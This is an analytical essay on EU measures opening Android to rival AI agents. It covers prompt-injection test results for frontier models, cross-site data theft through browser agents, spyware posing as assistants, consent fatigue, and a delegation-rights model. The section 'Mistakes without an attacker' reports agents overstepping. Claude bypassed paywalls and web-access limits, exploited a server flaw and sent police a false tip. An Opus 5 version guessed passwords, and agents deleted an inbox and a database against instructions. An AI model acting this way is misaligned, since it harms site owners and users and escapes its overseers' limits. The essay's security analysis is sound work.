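
These percentages apply only to pages where someone has planted an attack. Most pages contain none, so the percentages don't measure how likely the contact lens customer's errand is to go wrong.

In tests of Opus 4.6, every attack failed when the model was writing code, but an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it was operating a graphical interface. Screen automation on a phone is more like the graphical test, since the agent also works from pictures of a screen and can tap whatever it sees there.

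Safeguards outside the model help to varying degrees. With Opus 4.6, more than half of the persistent attackers still succeeded despite them. With Opus 5, they seem to have stopped the remaining successful attacks, at least in the 129 scenarios Anthropic tested. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Real attackers also adapt to defences. Anthropic has tried to imitate this when testing its Chrome extension, using an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work.

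Results also depend on the test. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, the model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark but did badly in the browser test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside content and 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions. These figures can't be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Opus 5, because the companies used different attacks.

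Google's models are vulnerable too. In the 2025 Gray Swan test, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Opus 4.5, and attackers succeeded up to 92% of the time against the weaker models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, includes a successful attack on the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. Apple cites a public competition in which attacks hidden in ordinary emails, documents or code succeeded against all 13 leading models. That only means some attack worked on each model, but it hardly supports exempting the system owner's agent.

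### Browser agents and the walls between websites

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading a page from another, so a dubious game site in one tab can't read the bank statement in the next. An agent that can see both might follow hidden instructions to copy the statement to the game site. The user's protection then depends on how well the agent resists this kind of attack, known as prompt injection.

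Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026. They used their own test pages and accounts, and stole data from one site through another in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for the same kind of theft if a prompt injection succeeded. The agents in Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox could do less and were safer.

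Browser ownership doesn't explain these results. Google's and Microsoft's agents each ran in their own company's browser, but Google's was among the riskier agents and Microsoft's was among the safer ones. Firefox was also in the safer group, even with Claude selected as its agent, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned most strongly against Claude for Chrome, which, as a browser extension, can insert code into web pages.

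Microsoft, whose Edge browser did well in the study, partly funded it through gifts. But Brave and Firefox did well for the same reason, so the pattern doesn't depend on Edge. The versions tested are nearly a year old, and any of these companies may have changed its design since.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes similar problems. It demonstrated data theft but did not name the products, because the companies declined to coordinate the disclosure. It recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, and *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examines this approach. Under such a policy, an agent reading the game site could not access the bank statement, even if hidden text fooled it.

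### Malicious apps posing as assistants

A hijacked agent usually has an honest provider that wants to fix it, but spyware has no such provider, so better training and filters don't protect against it. Apple gives the example of SharkBot, a banking trojan that misused Android's accessibility functions to read other apps, intercept security codes and start fraudulent transfers. In another case from 2024, researchers found Android apps that secretly recorded phone calls and background sound.

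The EU's Android decision did not enable the harm these apps caused. Apple's stronger argument is that official access could make such an app harder to detect. If any app may send the audio and images it captures to the cloud, data theft looks like permitted activity. Certification reduces this problem, except for ambient data such as the live microphone feed.

David Rogers runs the security company Copper Horse and used to chair the mobile industry's fraud and security group. In *Consultation on the proposed measures for Alphabet to ensure interoperability with Android* (2026), his response to the Commission's draft, he warned that spyware companies set up front companies, falsify documents and exploit smaller suppliers that have useful access. He found only one mention of the word "security" in the two documents published for comment, and it concerned updates. He thought the measures were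 likely to be disastrous for the people spyware customers target.

Rogers's description also suggests how certification could fail. A front company could submit a harmless assistant, get it certified and add spying features later. To stop this, someone would have to monitor certified apps and quickly suspend any that start spying. Google is well placed to do this, and the Android decision gives it the power to.

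The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) worries instead that Google's checks will exclude honest developers. In *DMA*, a summary of its response to the draft, FSFE asks that no developer should need a Google account or an agreement with Google to use Android's interoperability features. Google planned to make all Android developers register, identify themselves and pay a fee from September 2026. FSFE points out that this could expose some of them to surveillance or retaliation.

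According to Rogers, a well-funded spyware company could pass an identity check with false papers, while a volunteer with controversial software would have to give a real name. Registration probably works better against ordinary scammers, who would otherwise come back under a new name after every ban, but it can't replace checks on what the software does.

Keeping rivals out of the official interface might not make phones much safer. An agent can still try the accessibility functions that the SharkBot malware used, as the open-source agent in the Guangzhou court case did. Google has been restricting those functions, but disabled people need them. Android's Computer Control at least makes an assistant name its target apps beforehand, which gives the system a list to enforce.

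### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents can also overstep without anyone trying to trick them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude during tests and internal use:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
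- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web access.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

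Anthropic says the cases it has found of Claude bypassing site limits during internal tests had minimal effects, and that it told every agency involved and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic publishes some of the best results on prompt injection, but those tests don't measure whether an agent respects a fee or avoids submitting a form that it shouldn't. Its system card for Opus 5 gives app developers useful evidence of other behaviour that would alarm a shop or bank. After an accidental logout, an early version of the model tried to get back into a service by guessing common passwords. To the service, this must have looked like an attempted break-in, which helps explain why Chinese banks refused to let ByteDance's agent access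 their customers' accounts.

Such behaviour seems rare. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the internal activity it monitored. But a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 100 attempts in a million tasks, and the target apps would have to deal with them.

Apple describes two accidents in which agents deleted data. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the whole inbox of a director at Meta, who had told it to wait for confirmation. In April, a coding agent in Cursor hit a minor technical problem, used an unrelated permission, and deleted a company's database and backups in nine seconds. The company lost customer records and was offline for 30 hours.

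Apple uses these cases to argue against broad access for outside agents. Neither accident required a dishonest provider, and an agent from Apple or Google could make the same mistakes with the same permissions. The coding agent couldn't have deleted the backups if its permissions hadn't allowed it.

### Consent fatigue and other people's data

Android will ask users before it gives an assistant access to the microphone or other apps. Apple and Google doubt that asking protects anyone. People who see many permission requests tend to approve them without reading, a problem known as consent fatigue. Ashwini Rao, who co-founded the security company Eydle and signed Google's post, argues there that agents make consent fatigue "exponentially worse due to continuous multi-step tasks".

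Apple supports this concern with an experiment in which 205 people decided what data to give an AI agent. None chose appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% allowed too much. When the agent wrongly claimed to need certain data, 78.2% agreed to share it. In another study, people confused access to a phone's camera with access to its photo gallery.

The evidence that consent alone is a weak safeguard is convincing, but it doesn't justify system owners keeping the functions to themselves, because Gemini's users face similar requests. According to the University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab, the researchers who ran the experiment with 205 people propose automated permission management instead. They built a model that predicts what a user would want to allow, which leaves the user fewer decisions. This could reduce fatigue, but a wrong prediction would share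 data without anyone having looked at the request.

Apple also wants recurring prompts to remind people which apps have access, and it objects to the draft's instruction that Google avoid unnecessary prompts. This is hard to reconcile with Apple's evidence that people approve almost anything. A few prompts at important moments, such as before a payment, would probably work better than regular reminders.

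A user's consent is weakest when the data concern someone else. She can allow an agent to read her messages, but the people she corresponds with have had no say. Apple adds that an attacker who controls one person's phone can use it to deceive that person's contacts. It compares relying on individual consent to letting a driver decide whether a car should have brakes.

As the Commission points out, EU data protection law still applies to the agent provider, and the law recognises legal bases other than consent. But the sister can hardly complain about an upload she doesn't know about. Collecting less data would protect her better. For example, the agent could search the phone for the prescription and upload only the lens strength.

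A microphone that listens for wake words creates a similar problem for everyone in the room. In one study that Apple cites, ordinary television programmes and news set off voice assistants by accident. Burger King did this deliberately in 2017 with an advert that made viewers' Google Home speakers look up its burger. Both examples involve assistants made by large platform companies, so the risk comes from listening for a phrase, whoever makes the assistant.

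### Does the Cyber Resilience Act forbid broad access?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for digital products, including operating systems and apps. Apple says Google can't meet three of these requirements while also opening microphones, screens and other apps to outside agents. The three require products to limit their "attack surfaces" (the places where an attacker might get in), protect the integrity of data, and process only the data they need for their intended purpose.

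*The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) goes further and calls the two laws "structurally irreconcilable" when they apply to the same system features. EPICENTER, a group of twelve free-market think tanks, published the briefing on 9 April, before the Commission released its draft measures. In a blog post that Google quotes, the testing company DEKRA also says the laws conflict directly.

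Giving more agents deep access is in some tension with security, because each one gives attackers another possible way in, but the two are not necessarily incompatible. The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to limit attack surfaces based on an assessment of the risks, but not to eliminate them. Google created a new attack surface when it let Gemini operate other apps. If the Act permits that with suitable safeguards, it is hard to see why it would forbid the same access for an equally well-protected rival.

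The integrity exception in the Digital Markets Act also lets Google secure an interface while opening it. Năsulea and Năsulea themselves would give every app basic access and reserve deep system access for services certified under the Cyber Resilience Act. The certification scheme in the July decision is similar, though Google writes the conditions.

Their objection is strongest for ambient data, which the scheme doesn't cover. An app that translates Greek menus needs the camera for a few seconds, so giving it continuous access to the camera and microphone would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation. However, the app's developer also has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, and users can refuse the app access.

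Timing could cause a more practical problem. As adopted, most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027, about four months after Google's deadline for opening the Android features. During those months, rival assistants could have deep access without their makers having to meet the new security requirements.

Apple also mentions Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful AI models to reduce systemic risks and protect those models against cyberattacks. This argument is less persuasive, because ChatGPT's access to an Android phone's microphone has little to do with whether Google keeps its own model secure.

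### Does it matter who owns the agent?

The evidence suggests that the risk of hijacking and honest mistakes depends much more on an agent's abilities and safeguards than on who owns it. This evidence includes the seven browser agents and the large differences between Claude models. Apple unintentionally adds to it with its two examples of AI systems leaking data, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Vertex AI, which both come from large platform companies. Apple calls these real-world incidents, but researchers discovered the weaknesses and Apple cites no victims.

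Ownership matters more for malicious apps. Google is very unlikely to release spyware as Gemini, but an unknown developer might. The main difference is that Google has a reputation to lose and regulators know where to find it, which is also true of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google does have an advantage over those two companies because it can fix Android and Gemini together when a weakness involves both.

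Google's post cites $442 billion in yearly losses to scams and a survey in which 44% of users encountered a mobile scam every day. These figures are reasons to take fraud seriously, but like most of the figures in the post, they don't show how much more fraud there would be if rival agents had access.

Some of Google's supporters have an interest in the outcome. Besides the testing companies that might become certifiers, the signatories include the head of the cyber practice at Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm. Most are cybersecurity professionals, though, and their warnings may well be correct. Whether Rogers's warning about front companies is right doesn't depend on who benefits from it.

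It is easier to judge whether a company is using security as a pretext by looking at what it does with its own agent. Anthropic's concern is credible because it gave up something useful when it cut off live web access for its own tests. Google's position is more mixed. In August, it argued that standards for securing agents were still at an early stage, five months after it had released Gemini's screen automation, although it had taken the precaution of starting with six apps on a few phones. Amazon presented security concerns that American judges found unconvincing, while it continued to develop its own shopping agents.

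The Commission's April draft would have addressed this suspicion directly by requiring any verification Google introduced to apply to Google's own services too, and to be carried out by neutral outsiders. Apple called this a false equivalence, arguing that the system owner is responsible for the whole platform and audits its own components continuously. The owner does have that responsibility, but the prompt injection results give no reason to assume that Gemini would pass a test that ChatGPT fails.

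Apple's alternative is to put its own agent between the rival assistant and the phone. If ChatGPT needed the customer's lens prescription, for example, it would send a request to Apple's agent, which would find the prescription, remove anything irrelevant and ask her to confirm if necessary. This could protect her sister's messages much better than letting ChatGPT read them all. Prompt injection would still be possible, because a hijacked assistant could send Apple's agent a plausible request, and Apple's agent would have to read untrusted messages itself.

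## Market power when agents are let in or kept out

Apple proposes that rival assistants reach the iPhone only through its own agent, which would give it a lot of power over its competitors. A few system owners could dominate AI assistants by keeping the best functions of their phones to themselves. But opening phones to rival assistants could also concentrate power, because a popular agent that can enter every app may decide which shops get its users' orders.

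### Why one phone per person matters

Most people single-home on phones, meaning they use only one. They can install several assistants on it, but hardly anyone will buy a second phone because ChatGPT works better on that one. If Android gives ChatGPT fewer functions than Gemini, OpenAI has no other phone on which to offer Android users the missing functions.

Defaults add to this advantage. Someone whose home button opens Google's tools will probably try those first and, if they work well enough, may never look for another assistant.

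Scott Morton argues that a company with many users can use their requests to improve its models, which attracts more users. Rivals without access learn less and fall behind. Scott Morton fears that the market for AI services could tip very quickly, which is economists' term for passing the point after which one company is likely to take nearly all of a market.

This learning effect is probably stronger for agents than for chatbots. A company learns little from one more request for a pasta recipe, but it learns what to fix from a record of its agent getting stuck at a grocer's checkout. A rival that can't use screen automation on Android doesn't get such records from its users' phones. It can still train its agent on test phones and simulated apps, but it will miss many of the odd situations that real customers run into.

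### The comparison with Google Search

Scott Morton thinks Google is repeating what it did in search. In August 2024, a US court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through distribution agreements. Google paid Apple about 36% of search revenue, now more than $20 billion a year, to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. Makers of Android phones had to preinstall Google Search and put it on the home screen. Rival search engines therefore got too few queries to improve their results.

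Google has gone further with Gemini on Android than it did when it paid to be the default search engine on iPhones. iPhone users can switch search engines in settings, but Android has no setting that lets users give ChatGPT the screen automation that Gemini has.

OpenAI, however, built its lead in chatbots without owning a phone operating system. ChatGPT had about 70% of chatbot use in Europe in April 2026, according to StatCounter figures cited by ICLE, the law and economics centre that opposed the Android measures. Scott Morton acknowledges that competition among AI services is arguably stronger than it was in search when Google made its first exclusive deals, but doubts that this will last.

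The 70% figure also misses what agents do inside apps, such as ordering a taxi, because StatCounter counts visits that chatbots send to websites. It measures the market for answering questions, in which an assistant needs little from the phone. A company could lead that market and still lose the market for carrying out tasks if its agent can't operate other apps.

In September 2025, the judge in the US search case against Google barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app, although it may still pay for placement. The order addresses only part of Scott Morton's concern because it doesn't require Google to share Android's functions.

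### Apple's partnership with Google

Apple and Google announced on 12 January 2026 that Apple would base its next generation of AI models on Gemini. Apple will reportedly pay about $1 billion a year. Scott Morton points out that this payment is hard to interpret because Google could offset it by raising the much larger amount it pays Apple for search.

Scott Morton worries that the agreement could close the iPhone to other AI providers. Google would then have an advantage on both of the main phone systems in Europe. The Android decision doesn't cover the agreement, so Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate it separately. This seems reasonable, since too few details are public for outsiders to tell whether the contract limits Apple's use of other models.

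But supplying a model to Apple differs from being the default search engine, which brought Google people's queries and the resulting advertising revenue. Apple says Siri will look up facts in Apple's own database and discard personal data afterwards. If so, Google may earn a fee while learning little from iPhone users, and Apple could later replace Gemini if the contract allows it. The greater loss for competition may be that Apple now has less reason to develop a strong model of its own.

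Article 6(7) still applies to Apple when Siri uses Google's model, because Siri is still Apple's service. Scott Morton is right about this, but goes too far in arguing that the partnership largely defeats Apple's privacy objections. Running a Gemini model under Apple's control exposes less data than letting another company's assistant read a user's messages directly.

### What a marketplace loses to an agent

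Suppose a marketplace charges sellers a 15% commission and $1 for each click on an advert. If a customer clicks on an advert and buys a $40 kettle, the marketplace gets $7. If an agent buys the kettle there without clicking on an advert, the marketplace gets $6. If the agent buys it from the manufacturer's own website, the marketplace gets nothing.

A business that earns commissions may therefore welcome agents, as long as they keep ordering through it, but one that relies on advertising starts losing money as soon as agents replace human visitors. Google earned $264 billion from advertising in 2024, according to *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, and Amazon earned about $56 billion from it that year. Agents threaten only part of this revenue, since people will still watch videos and browse for pleasure, but nobody knows how large that part is.

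The marketplace also learns less about its customers. When people shop for themselves, it can see which kettles they compared and which they rejected. When an agent shops for them, it may see only one search and one order. The marketplace's recommendations then get worse, while the agent provider learns what its users buy across many shops.

Sellers may start paying the agent provider for prominence instead. Rothschild and colleagues think some form of paid ranking is very likely wherever a few companies control how agents find businesses. Paid ranking by an agent could be harder to notice than an advert in search results, because a user who asks for "a good kettle" may see only the one the agent picked.

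Agent providers already influence where orders go. Gemini can shop at Blinkit, which is on its list, but not at Zepto, and OpenAI has an agreement with Etsy. Being on the list is clearly valuable to a shop, though these examples don't show that anyone has paid for a better position.

Rothschild and colleagues also describe a much better outcome for small businesses. If a traveller's agent could negotiate directly with a hotel's agent, neither would need a booking site to standardise the conversation. Booking sites would still be useful for checking hotels and settling disputes, but because agents could easily switch between them, the sites would have to compete harder and would probably earn less. This outcome depends on agents being free to deal with any business, which an agent provider that profits from choosing the businesses has little reason to allow.

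### Do large apps have to fight agents?

*Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* concludes from these losses that the largest platforms must resist AI agents. They could develop their own, but Amazon's shopping agent, for example, can't also arrange a flight, a hotel and a ride from the airport. People planning a trip will prefer a general agent that can, and will then start with it for everything else. Withholding APIs won't stop agents that work through the screen, so the paper predicts that platforms will consider sabotaging them.

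The argument assumes that platforms can't agree with agent providers on how to share the money, but sometimes they can. Meituan refused ByteDance's agent in 11 apps but reportedly joined WeChat's, which suggests that it objected to the terms rather than to agents in general. The paper discusses such cooperation and describes disruption as "a possible outcome, not an inevitable one", which is a more defensible claim than the one in its title.

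Lost advertising can't explain every refusal either. Banks don't depend on customers looking at adverts, yet several Chinese banks turned ByteDance's agent away.

Another objection is that platforms have little to fear from agents, because they hold years of purchase histories that no new agent can match. The paper argues that agents will collect their own data as people use them for shopping, travel and food, and that this data will show connections between these activities that no single platform can see. This seems right for data about what people want, but a shop also knows which kettles broke and which were returned, and an agent provider will find that much harder to learn.

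### Could agents make closed platforms impossible?

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that agents will make interoperability cheap and effectively unavoidable. An agent can translate between two companies' data formats without a programmer writing the connection. If a company offers no API, the agent can use the same pages as a human customer. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human rate of 78.24%.

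AI agents could make it harder for platforms to lock people in. An agent could copy someone's playlists to another music service or compare prices across shops that never agreed to be compared. People could also use several services at once without keeping them all up to date themselves.

Marro and Torr argue convincingly that many services don't work together simply because nobody has paid to connect them. A small shop with no programmers might be glad if an agent could use its website as it is.

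They are less convincing about companies that want to keep agents out. An agent may be able to press a button in WeChat, but that doesn't help if Tencent logs the user out. *Superplatforms* also treats agents that work through the screen as very hard to block, yet big Chinese apps blocked ByteDance's within a week, apparently by recognising the phone.

Marro and Torr also accept that agents should respect platforms' fees, traffic limits and contracts. This weakens their case considerably, because a clause like eBay's ban on buy-for-me agents is enough to keep out any agent that respects contracts, however skilled it is.

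Agents also leave some other kinds of lock-in in place. An agent can export a user's messages from WhatsApp, but it can't make the user's friends move to another messaging app. People may also become locked in to the agent itself once it has stored their preferences and has access to their accounts. Marro and Torr recognise this danger and recommend open-source agents and common standards. These would make switching easier, but they wouldn't stop most people from choosing the same agent.

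### Would equal access mainly help OpenAI?

ICLE argues that Google is the challenger in AI assistants and that the Android measures help the companies ahead of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have the staff and money to use all the new functions immediately, while Google loses one of its main ways to compete, which is to make Gemini work unusually well with Android. ICLE makes the same objection to forcing Meta to readmit rivals to WhatsApp.

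It also gives reasons to doubt that Android is an important gateway for AI services. Gemini had about 813 million monthly sessions on desktop computers in October 2025 and 369 million on mobile devices. Drafting and research are easier on a large screen.

These two arguments don't fit together very well, because phones must matter quite a lot for AI if deep integration with Android is one of Google's best competitive advantages. If phones matter little, Google loses little by sharing Android's functions. The session figures also date from before Gemini could operate other apps, and people may well order taxis on a phone even if they write reports on a laptop.

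ICLE is right that large AI companies will benefit, and probably sooner than small ones. But the measures end Google's exclusive use of certain functions without requiring it to make Gemini worse, and Google can still compete through the quality of its models and its knowledge of its own system. A start-up gets the same functions for free, whereas without the measures it would have to negotiate with Google or a phone manufacturer.

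ITIF considers such negotiations sufficient. It points to Perplexity, which persuaded Samsung to preload its app, with its own wake phrase, on phones. That example weakens the claim that Google can shut everyone out. However, Perplexity was already well known, and a deal with one manufacturer doesn't cover other manufacturers' phones.

The European Commission also overlooks some costs to the small app companies that ACT represents. In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), it responds to complaints about cost by saying that the DMA imposes compliance costs on a handful of very large companies and none on small firms. This is true of legal compliance, but the Commission doesn't count other costs, such as what a pet shop spends sorting out an agent's mistaken order.

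### Does sharing discourage investment?

ITIF's other main objection is that rivals will free-ride. Google pays to develop a function, rivals get it for free, and Google can't charge even a reasonable licence fee to recover its costs. Google may then develop fewer new functions. ITIF adds that rivals might also lose money adapting to a function that fails.

The objection that required access discourages investment is stronger for future functions than for existing ones, which Google has already invested in. Under the Android decision, Google won't have a head start in the EU with new functions of the 11 features, and a company has less reason to pay for an invention if it expects competitors to get it on the same day.

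Google would still have other reasons to improve Android. Better functions help sell Android phones, on which Google earns money from search and its app store. The duty to share also applies only in the EU. Apple's decision to keep Siri AI off European iPhones is good evidence that such duties can delay a product, but Apple still developed Siri AI for customers elsewhere. The incentive to do so could weaken if more countries adopted the same rule, and Scott Morton suggests that Australia, Korea, Japan and Brazil may want to follow the EU. Wider adoption would strengthen the rule, but it would also strengthen the objection that the rule discourages companies from developing new functions.

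Exclusive access discourages investment as well, because few people will fund a phone agent that Google can shut out. European companies receive 6% of global funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for American ones. Scott Morton expects equal access to raise the return on founding an AI company in Europe, and even expects ambitious founders to move there. This is optimistic, because the measures protect any company that serves European users, including one based in San Francisco. The benefit to European consumers therefore seems much more certain than the benefit to European start-ups.

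ITIF also argues that competition policy should protect rivals that are already as efficient as Google, not help less efficient ones catch up. That distinction is difficult to apply here because the restriction ITIF wants to preserve partly causes rivals' inefficiency. An assistant that can't use the phone's low-power chip to listen for its wake word will drain the battery faster than Gemini, however well its developers write it.

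### Could an assistant become a gatekeeper?

The Commission published its first review of the DMA on 28 April 2026, the day after its draft measures for Android. It concluded that the law was fit for purpose and didn't need amending, but named AI and cloud computing as priorities. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied the review, many of those consulted wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly. Many others wanted to extend the law, for example with a new category for AI models and chatbots. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers, thought the AI sector was competitive and too young to regulate further.

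The Commission has begun with enforcement. It also promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, a category the DMA already covers, and it may investigate whether AI services need their own category. ICLE notes that without one, the Commission can designate a stand-alone AI company only if its product fits an existing category, such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants.

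Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* argues that the DMA's definition of a virtual assistant could include ChatGPT and Claude. The definition covers software that processes a user's requests and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An agent that orders groceries fits this much better than a chatbot that only answers questions, which is a doubtful case. Assistants therefore come closer to meeting the definition as they gain access to other apps.

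By April, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the DMA's size thresholds. Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* that in June large technology companies were giving EU officials user numbers for their assistants. The assistants under discussion included those of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission has not announced a decision.

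*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million users in the EU. That is more than three times the DMA's threshold for monthly users. But to qualify as a gatekeeper, ChatGPT would normally have to stay above the threshold for three years and also have enough business users. A virtual assistant's business users are the developers who make their apps or functions available through it. A shop that builds a connection to ChatGPT would count, but one whose app an agent operates through the screen presumably wouldn't.

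The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. The designation doesn't require it to treat shops or rival services equally.

The Commission can regulate ChatGPT under the DMA before it meets the law's thresholds. In December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which don't meet them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*). It could also impose a limited set of duties on a company that doesn't yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will, though it has never used this power.

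The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the Commission to designate dominant assistants as gatekeepers immediately. A full designation would address some of the dangers of agents acting as intermediaries. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies, and must apply fair and non-discriminatory conditions to its ranking. If OpenAI sold kettles, for instance, ChatGPT couldn't favour them. Users could also take their data to another assistant, which would make switching easier.

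Immediate designation would be easier to justify for ChatGPT than for the smaller assistants. The Commission would still have to show that businesses rely on ChatGPT to reach customers, and its popularity as a source of answers doesn't establish that. The case will become much stronger if shops start to get a large share of their orders through it.

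## Proposals for deciding who controls agent access

If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a gatekeeper, OpenAI would have to treat shops more fairly, but shops could still block ChatGPT. Several proposals address when shops may do so.

Suppose a customer wants a particular coffee grinder, and a large American shop shows its lowest prices only to logged-in members. The customer's agent logs in to her account, reads the member price, checks six other shops and buys the grinder wherever it costs least. The shop wants to block the agent because it adds to the load on the shop's servers, ignores adverts and often buys elsewhere.

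The proposals give four main answers to who should decide:

- The platform decides, in this case the shop. This is roughly the position today.
- The user decides, and the shop has to accept the agent she picks.
- An agent that meets a published safety standard gets in, and the shop may refuse any other.
- The system owner runs its own agent, which handles requests from everyone else's. This is Apple's proposal.

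### The right to delegate

*Delegation Rights* gives the most precise version of the customer's claim. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorise an automated agent to use privileges that the account holder already has. Four conditions keep the right narrow:

- **Revocable.** The customer can withdraw her permission without closing her account.
- **Identity-preserving.** She remains the account holder, and the agent only represents her.
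- **Scope-limited.** The agent can't do anything that she couldn't do herself or hasn't authorised.
- **Mode-specific.** The right concerns how she uses her account. It gives her no claim to a new API or to a way around the shop's security checks.

This differs from a right to data portability, because a shop can let customers export their order history and still ban agents. It also differs from ordinary API access, where the shop decides which functions to offer and to whom.

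The right would let the agent read the member price, since the customer could read it herself. It wouldn't let a company copy the shop's whole catalogue through her account. An agent that checks one price every ten minutes for a month is a harder case, because a customer could do that by hand but none would.

### How control affects investment

*Delegation Rights* uses an economic model to compare the rules. The customer invests effort in setting up the agent and checking its work. The agent provider invests in making the agent reliable and safe at a particular shop, and the shop invests in its servers, logins and fraud detection. All three invest before they bargain over the gains, and their investments would be hard to use elsewhere.

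If *u*, *a* and *p* stand for the investments of the user, the agent provider and the platform, their joint surplus is:

V = B × u^α × a^β × p^γ

B sets the overall scale, and the exponents set how much each investment matters. Because the terms multiply, each investment is worth more when the others are larger. The agent also creates risks for the shop and for other people, such as fraud, data leaks and overloaded servers. The expected cost of these risks is:

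K = r ÷ (1 + m × a)

Here *r* is the risk if the provider invests nothing, and *m* is how effectively its investment reduces that risk.

The three parties divide V − K according to the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which they could join. What a party adds depends on what the others could achieve without it, so the legal rule affects how much each party gets. If the shop controls access, the customer and the provider can achieve nothing there without its agreement. If the customer controls access, the customer and the provider can use the agent without the shop's help and get part of the benefit.

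Suppose that a purchase made with an agent is worth $12 in total to the customer, the shop and the agent's provider. Without the agent, the customer and the shop could get $6 between them. Without the customer, the provider and the shop could get nothing. If the shop controls access, the customer gets $5, the provider $2 and the shop $5. If the customer instead has a right to use the agent without the shop's permission, and doing so without the shop's help is worth $3 to the customer and the provider together, the customer gets $5.50, the provider $2.50 and the shop $4.

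The shop therefore gained a dollar from its power to refuse. A provider that expects the shop to use this power will invest less in making its agent work there, which economists call the hold-up problem. In the model, the fallback is the value of using the agent without the shop's help. A delegation right raises the provider's reward for an extra unit of investment by one sixth of what that unit adds to the fallback.

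User control also leaves the provider with too little incentive to reduce risk, because the provider gets only a third of the benefit. If better records would save the three parties a total of $3 in fraud but cost the provider $2 to build, the provider won't build them, because its share of the savings is only $1.

### Certified delegation in numbers

Under certified delegation, a regulator or certifier sets a maximum risk cost. An agent whose risk cost is at or below the maximum gets the same protection as under user control, and the shop can refuse any agent above it. A provider therefore qualifies if it invests at least (r ÷ maximum − 1) ÷ m.

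The paper's baseline simulation assumes these values:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Scale of the surplus, B | 10 |
| Exponents for user, provider and platform | 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 |
| Cost coefficients for user, provider and platform (cost is half the coefficient times the investment squared) | 1.00, 1.20, 0.80 |
| Risk without investment, r | 0.15 |
| Effect of investment on risk, m | 2 |
| Scaling factor for user and platform without the provider | 0.60 |
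| Scaling factor for provider and platform without the user | 0.30 |
| Scaling factor for user and provider without the platform, under user control | 0.25 |

Welfare, defined as the surplus minus the risk cost and all three parties' investment costs, is highest when the maximum risk cost is 0.0305. That maximum requires an investment of (0.15 ÷ 0.0305 − 1) ÷ 2, or about 1.96.

| Rule | Provider's investment | Risk cost from the formula | Welfare | Loss compared with the ideal |
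|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 0.0497 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 0.0475 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 0.0305 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Welfare is 10.90 in the ideal case, where everyone invests the amount that is best for all three together. The paper reports lower risk costs than these, but its formula doesn't produce the lower figures.

Certification halves the loss, but hardly any of the gain comes from safety. Compared with user control, welfare rises by 0.87, of which only 0.017 comes from a lower risk cost. The rest comes from the provider's larger investment making the agent more useful. The model uses one number for both safety and usefulness, so a provider that adds security records to meet the standard also gets better at finding products. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate these effects. If safety work were a separate expense,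 much of the gain could disappear.

Platform control doesn't even reduce risk in this simulation, because the provider invests less and the agent still gets access after bargaining. To map where each rule does better, the paper raises *r* to 0.50 and assumes that only 15% of the provider's investment under user control goes into security. Platform control then does better in about 46% of the combinations tested.

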